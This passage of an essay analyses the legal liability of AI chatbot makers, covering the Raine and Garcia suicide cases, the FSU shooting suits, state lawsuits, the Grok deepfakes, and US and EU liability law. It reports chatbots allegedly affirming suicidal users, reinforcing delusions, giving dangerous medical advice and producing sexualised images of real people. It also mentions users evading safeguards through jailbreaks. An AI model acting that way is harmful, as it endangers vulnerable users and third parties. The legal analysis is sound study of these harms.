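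Causation may be harder for the family to prove. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* points out that many factors influence a suicide, so courts will have to examine each case separately. An investigator can rerun ChatGPT's side of the conversation, but that can't settle causation. If ChatGPT had answered differently in the first week, Adam's later messages would have been different too, and the investigator can't reproduce what he would have written.

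Sampling randomness hardly matters in a case like this because its effects tend to even out over thousands of messages. A pattern that persists is good evidence about the model and the product built on it. Plaintiffs in similar cases likewise blame lasting features of ChatGPT, including its memory of personal details, its human-like manner and its tendency to affirm whatever the user feels, according to the petition reproduced with Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

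In February 2026 the court brought *Raine* and 11 other cases together, over the Raine family's objection. It paused them until a judge took charge of the group, which delayed any early ruling on whether the claims were legally sound.

### What courts have decided so far

The most important American ruling on claims that an AI output led to injury is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with a Character.AI chatbot imitating a television character. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. According to *The Listener’s First Amendment*, she treated Character.AI as a product for those claims without holding that it is one.

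The companies had argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Conway answered that they had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech (Brittain, 2025). In July she refused to let the companies appeal early (*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026), and the case settled in January 2026 without a verdict on causation or an appeal ruling.

Whether a chatbot is a product remains disputed. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, which would rule out strict product liability. Negligence claims would still be available but would depend heavily on the facts about causation.

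Much depends on who is suing, as two cases about one killing show. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief in conspiracies against him. Both estates are suing OpenAI, and Courthouse News reports that they make the same kinds of claim, including defective design and failure to warn. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the son's case, but ruled only on the procedural question of whether it could run alongside the mother's.

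The outputs are the same in both cases. OpenAI can argue that Soelberg's own conduct should reduce what his estate receives, but it can't make that argument against the estate of Adams, who was the victim. To defeat her estate's claim, it would have to argue that her son's violence was an unforeseeable intervening act, or that ChatGPT was neither defective nor a cause of her death.

### The Florida State University shooting

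In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim alleges that the accused, a student there, used ChatGPT to plan the attack and asked it when the area around the student union was busiest. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports her argument that OpenAI should have included a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate. The accused has pleaded not guilty.

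OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing about the planned attack and no obligation to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 it asked the court to dismiss three more suits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that it argued in those suits that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. The widow has also had to argue that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

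OpenAI's liability depends largely on what it needed to foresee. It couldn't have predicted this attack from a question about busy times on campus, which thousands of harmless people might ask. But Florida courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable risk of the general kind of harm that occurred, and anyone could foresee that some users would plan violence.

OpenAI's best argument against a duty to report is that attackers are so rare that even an accurate detector would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 of a billion users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about a million innocent people, or 10,000 for each attacker. Calling the police on all of them would be unreasonable. Refusing to continue the conversation, or having a person read it, would burden innocent users much less,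 so a court could reject a duty to warn and still find that OpenAI should have done something.

OpenAI also has a point that ChatGPT's factual answers may have made no difference to the attack if the accused could have learned the same things from a search engine or by walking past the building. That argument is weaker if the plaintiffs can show that the conversations encouraged him.

If the claims succeed, OpenAI may not be able to shift most of the cost to the gunman. Florida's Supreme Court held in 1997 that a careless defendant can't reduce its share of the damages by blaming someone else's deliberate crime if its own carelessness made that crime foreseeable. Without this rule, a jury would probably assign nearly all the blame to the criminal, and a duty to guard against crime would have very little effect.

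### The states' lawsuits

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their main claim, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company described its products as safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The examples include encouraging violence and suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and reinforcing delusions. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

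This approach avoids some of the hardest questions in *Raine*. A state bringing a consumer-protection case usually has to show that a company misled the public, and doesn't normally have to prove that a particular conversation caused a death. The state can use the harmful outputs as evidence that the safety claims were false. OpenAI could respond that words like "trustworthy" are too general to count as promises, or that rare failures don't make a claim of safety misleading. The second response would make the case depend largely on how often the model fails, which a handful of alarming transcripts can't establish.

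The states also complain that some of the safeguards are easy to get around. If they are right, that weakens OpenAI's defence in *Raine*, because it is less convincing to blame someone for evading a safeguard when doing so takes little effort.

Florida had filed a similar suit in June. A federal judge returned it to the state courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Nine state courts may therefore consider many of the same claims and rule on them differently.

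### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, put the responsibility on users, saying that those who made illegal content with it would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

Holding the user responsible has some merit. The user chose the victim, supplied the photograph and asked for the image, so the output was what the user intended rather than the result of bad luck or a misunderstanding. Anyone who deliberately makes a harmful image of a real person should answer for it.

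However, the user's guilt doesn't clear the company. If a simple request is enough, the elicitation probability is high and eliciting the output takes almost no effort, so xAI could easily have found the problem by testing. It could also have blocked the whole category of request, which no individual victim could do. The women in the pictures hadn't typed anything, so they have no fault for a court to set against their claims.

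In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't settle whether the company that generated the image owes the victim damages.

A proposed class action against xAI by women who appear in such images may help answer that. In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling was about where and when to hear the case, so it doesn't establish that xAI is liable.

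### What the new statutes change

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, if a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue in defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore covers operators and some users as well as developers. It presumably also prevents a provider from arguing that the harmful words were chosen by random sampling.

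The law still lets defendants use other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's comparative fault. It would not bar OpenAI's argument in *Raine*, because the company blames the user and not the AI. A provider could also argue that a failure was too rare to foresee.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. American courts are still arguing about whether it is one. Under the directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the damage can include medically recognised psychological harm.

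Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use when they decide what safety people can expect. Under the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children. That might well cover a distressed teenager who evades a filter, but probably not an expert who spends seven hours on a jailbreak.

Courts can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but a third party's contribution to the injury doesn't reduce what the provider owes the injured person. A jailbreaker who hurts himself may therefore get nothing, while a bystander he hurts could recover the full amount from the provider if the product was defective and helped cause the injury. A provider's terms of use can't exclude this liability.

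The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. The directive makes this easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely. The company can rebut the presumption. These rules could matter a great deal for language models, because the provider holds the logs, the old model versions and the sampling settings.

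Chatbot providers might escape liability because the preamble also says that information is not a product. Under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021 that a newspaper wasn't a defective product when it advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A provider could compare a chatbot's bad medical advice to that column. Courts have yet to settle whether the comparison holds. It probably doesn't, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice has malfunctioned as software, whereas the only thing wrong with the newspaper was the advice printed in it.

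### A faulty unit or a faulty design?

Two recent lawsuits involve fairly ordinary medical questions. A Florida pastor alleges that bad advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. If a model gives such an answer once in a million times and a safe one otherwise, is that a defect?

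A single dangerous answer seems to fit what product law calls a manufacturing defect, which is a fault in one unit of a product. If a bottle with a hidden crack explodes in a customer's hand, the bottler is liable however careful it was and however rare such bottles are.

California courts define a manufacturing defect as a difference from the maker's intended result or from other apparently identical units. The dangerous answer surely differs from what the provider intended, especially if it breaks the provider's published rules. But every user had the same model, with the same small chance of giving that answer. Nothing went wrong in making one user's copy, and the software sampled from the model's probabilities as its engineers had designed it to, so the failure looks like a property of the design.

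Whether a bad answer counts as a manufacturing defect or a design defect could decide who pays. In the example with 100 million medical questions, treating each bad answer as a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bottle, would make the provider pay the whole $50 million, whether or not it could have prevented any of the injuries. If the bad answers are design defects, and a check that prevents half of them would cost $40 million, the provider may owe nothing and the 100 injured users would bear the loss.

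The design approach seems to describe better how a language model works. The appeal of the cracked-bottle approach is that the provider can spread the cost of rare injuries over all its customers. Lawmakers who want that result could create it another way, such as with a compensation fund, without pretending that a sampled answer is a separate product.

The design approach also brings problems of proof. The National Law Review notes that AI developers may argue that the usual analysis doesn't fit a model, because nobody can trace an output to a particular piece of programming. But a plaintiff shouldn't need to find the faulty line of code. Experts could send the same prompt many times to the original system and to one with a proposed safeguard, then compare how likely each is to produce the harmful output.

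The ordinary standard of proof can give strange results. A plaintiff must usually show that a safer design would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If a court relies on the excess fraction alone, here the share of the risk that a safeguard would remove, that share must be more than half, so the original design must be more than twice as risky as the safer one. Suppose the safeguard lowers the rate from 10 harmful answers per million to 6. It would prevent 40% of the injuries, but every plaintiff would lose. If it lowers the rate to 4, it would prevent 60%, and every plaintiff could win full damages, including the 40% who would have been injured anyway. Courts could avoid this jump by awarding each plaintiff 40% or 60% of the loss, as some already do when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery.

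### Does a published failure rate make harm foreseeable?

A provider that publishes a failure rate shows that it knows about the failures. It doesn't need to know which user will be harmed, just as a bottler doesn't need to know who will pick up a cracked bottle. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. It also reported that its latest model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version.

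After these figures came out, OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't foresee bad answers to people at risk. But they came out six months after Adam Raine's death, so they don't prove what the company knew when he died. The 9% failure rate also comes from deliberately hard test conversations, so multiplying it by 1.2 million people would greatly exaggerate the number of failures.

Whether a provider was careless depends on whether it did enough to prevent harm, given the error rate and the number of users. Carmakers can forecast roughly how many people will die in their cars next year, and that alone doesn't make them careless. An error rate of one in a million may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for medicine doses. At the same rate, a service with a billion users should take more precautions than one with a thousand, because the same safeguard protects more people.

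Companies may avoid measuring failures so that plaintiffs can't use the results. Courts can limit this by asking what a reasonable provider would have known, so that deliberate ignorance is no defence. They might also treat thorough testing as evidence of care, if the provider acted on what it found.

### The case against heavy liability

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley made an early attempt to think through these incentives in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). They argued that AI companies shouldn't have blanket immunity, but that liability may depend on technical details, so courts should consider which designs their rulings encourage.

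The Free Speech Center worries that if developers face broad liability for advice that later leads to harm, they will restrict what their models can say. A patient injured by a bad answer may sue for millions, while one who misses a warning sign because the model refused to answer will probably never know, let alone sue. A provider that pays for every harmful answer but gets little credit for helpful ones will make its models refuse too often.

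AEI's analysis objects more broadly that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most injury claims would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the very demanding test for incitement to violence. That would protect useful information, but also a provider that ignored cheap ways to make its product safer. Conway's ruling in *Garcia* avoided this result at an early stage of the case, and no higher court has reviewed it.

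The worry about over-refusal is strongest against a rule that makes providers pay for every injury. It is weaker against negligence or a risk-benefit test, because under either one a court can count the value of the answers that a safeguard would block. A court would be misapplying the risk-benefit test if it accepted a much more restrictive model as the "safer design" without counting what its users had lost.

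Critics also fear that heavy liability excuses deliberate misuse. If the provider always pays, someone who spends days breaking its safeguards has less reason to stop, and other customers bear the cost through higher prices. Comparative fault and the EU directive both address this by treating the attacker and the victim differently. The attacker's own claim can fail while the victim's succeeds, and the provider can seek repayment from the attacker, although few attackers could afford it.

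Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in September 2026 several US senators from both parties called for both makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses it. When a jailbreak hurts a third person, holding both liable seems fairer than choosing one, provided that the maker's liability depends on whether it could reasonably have prevented the harm.
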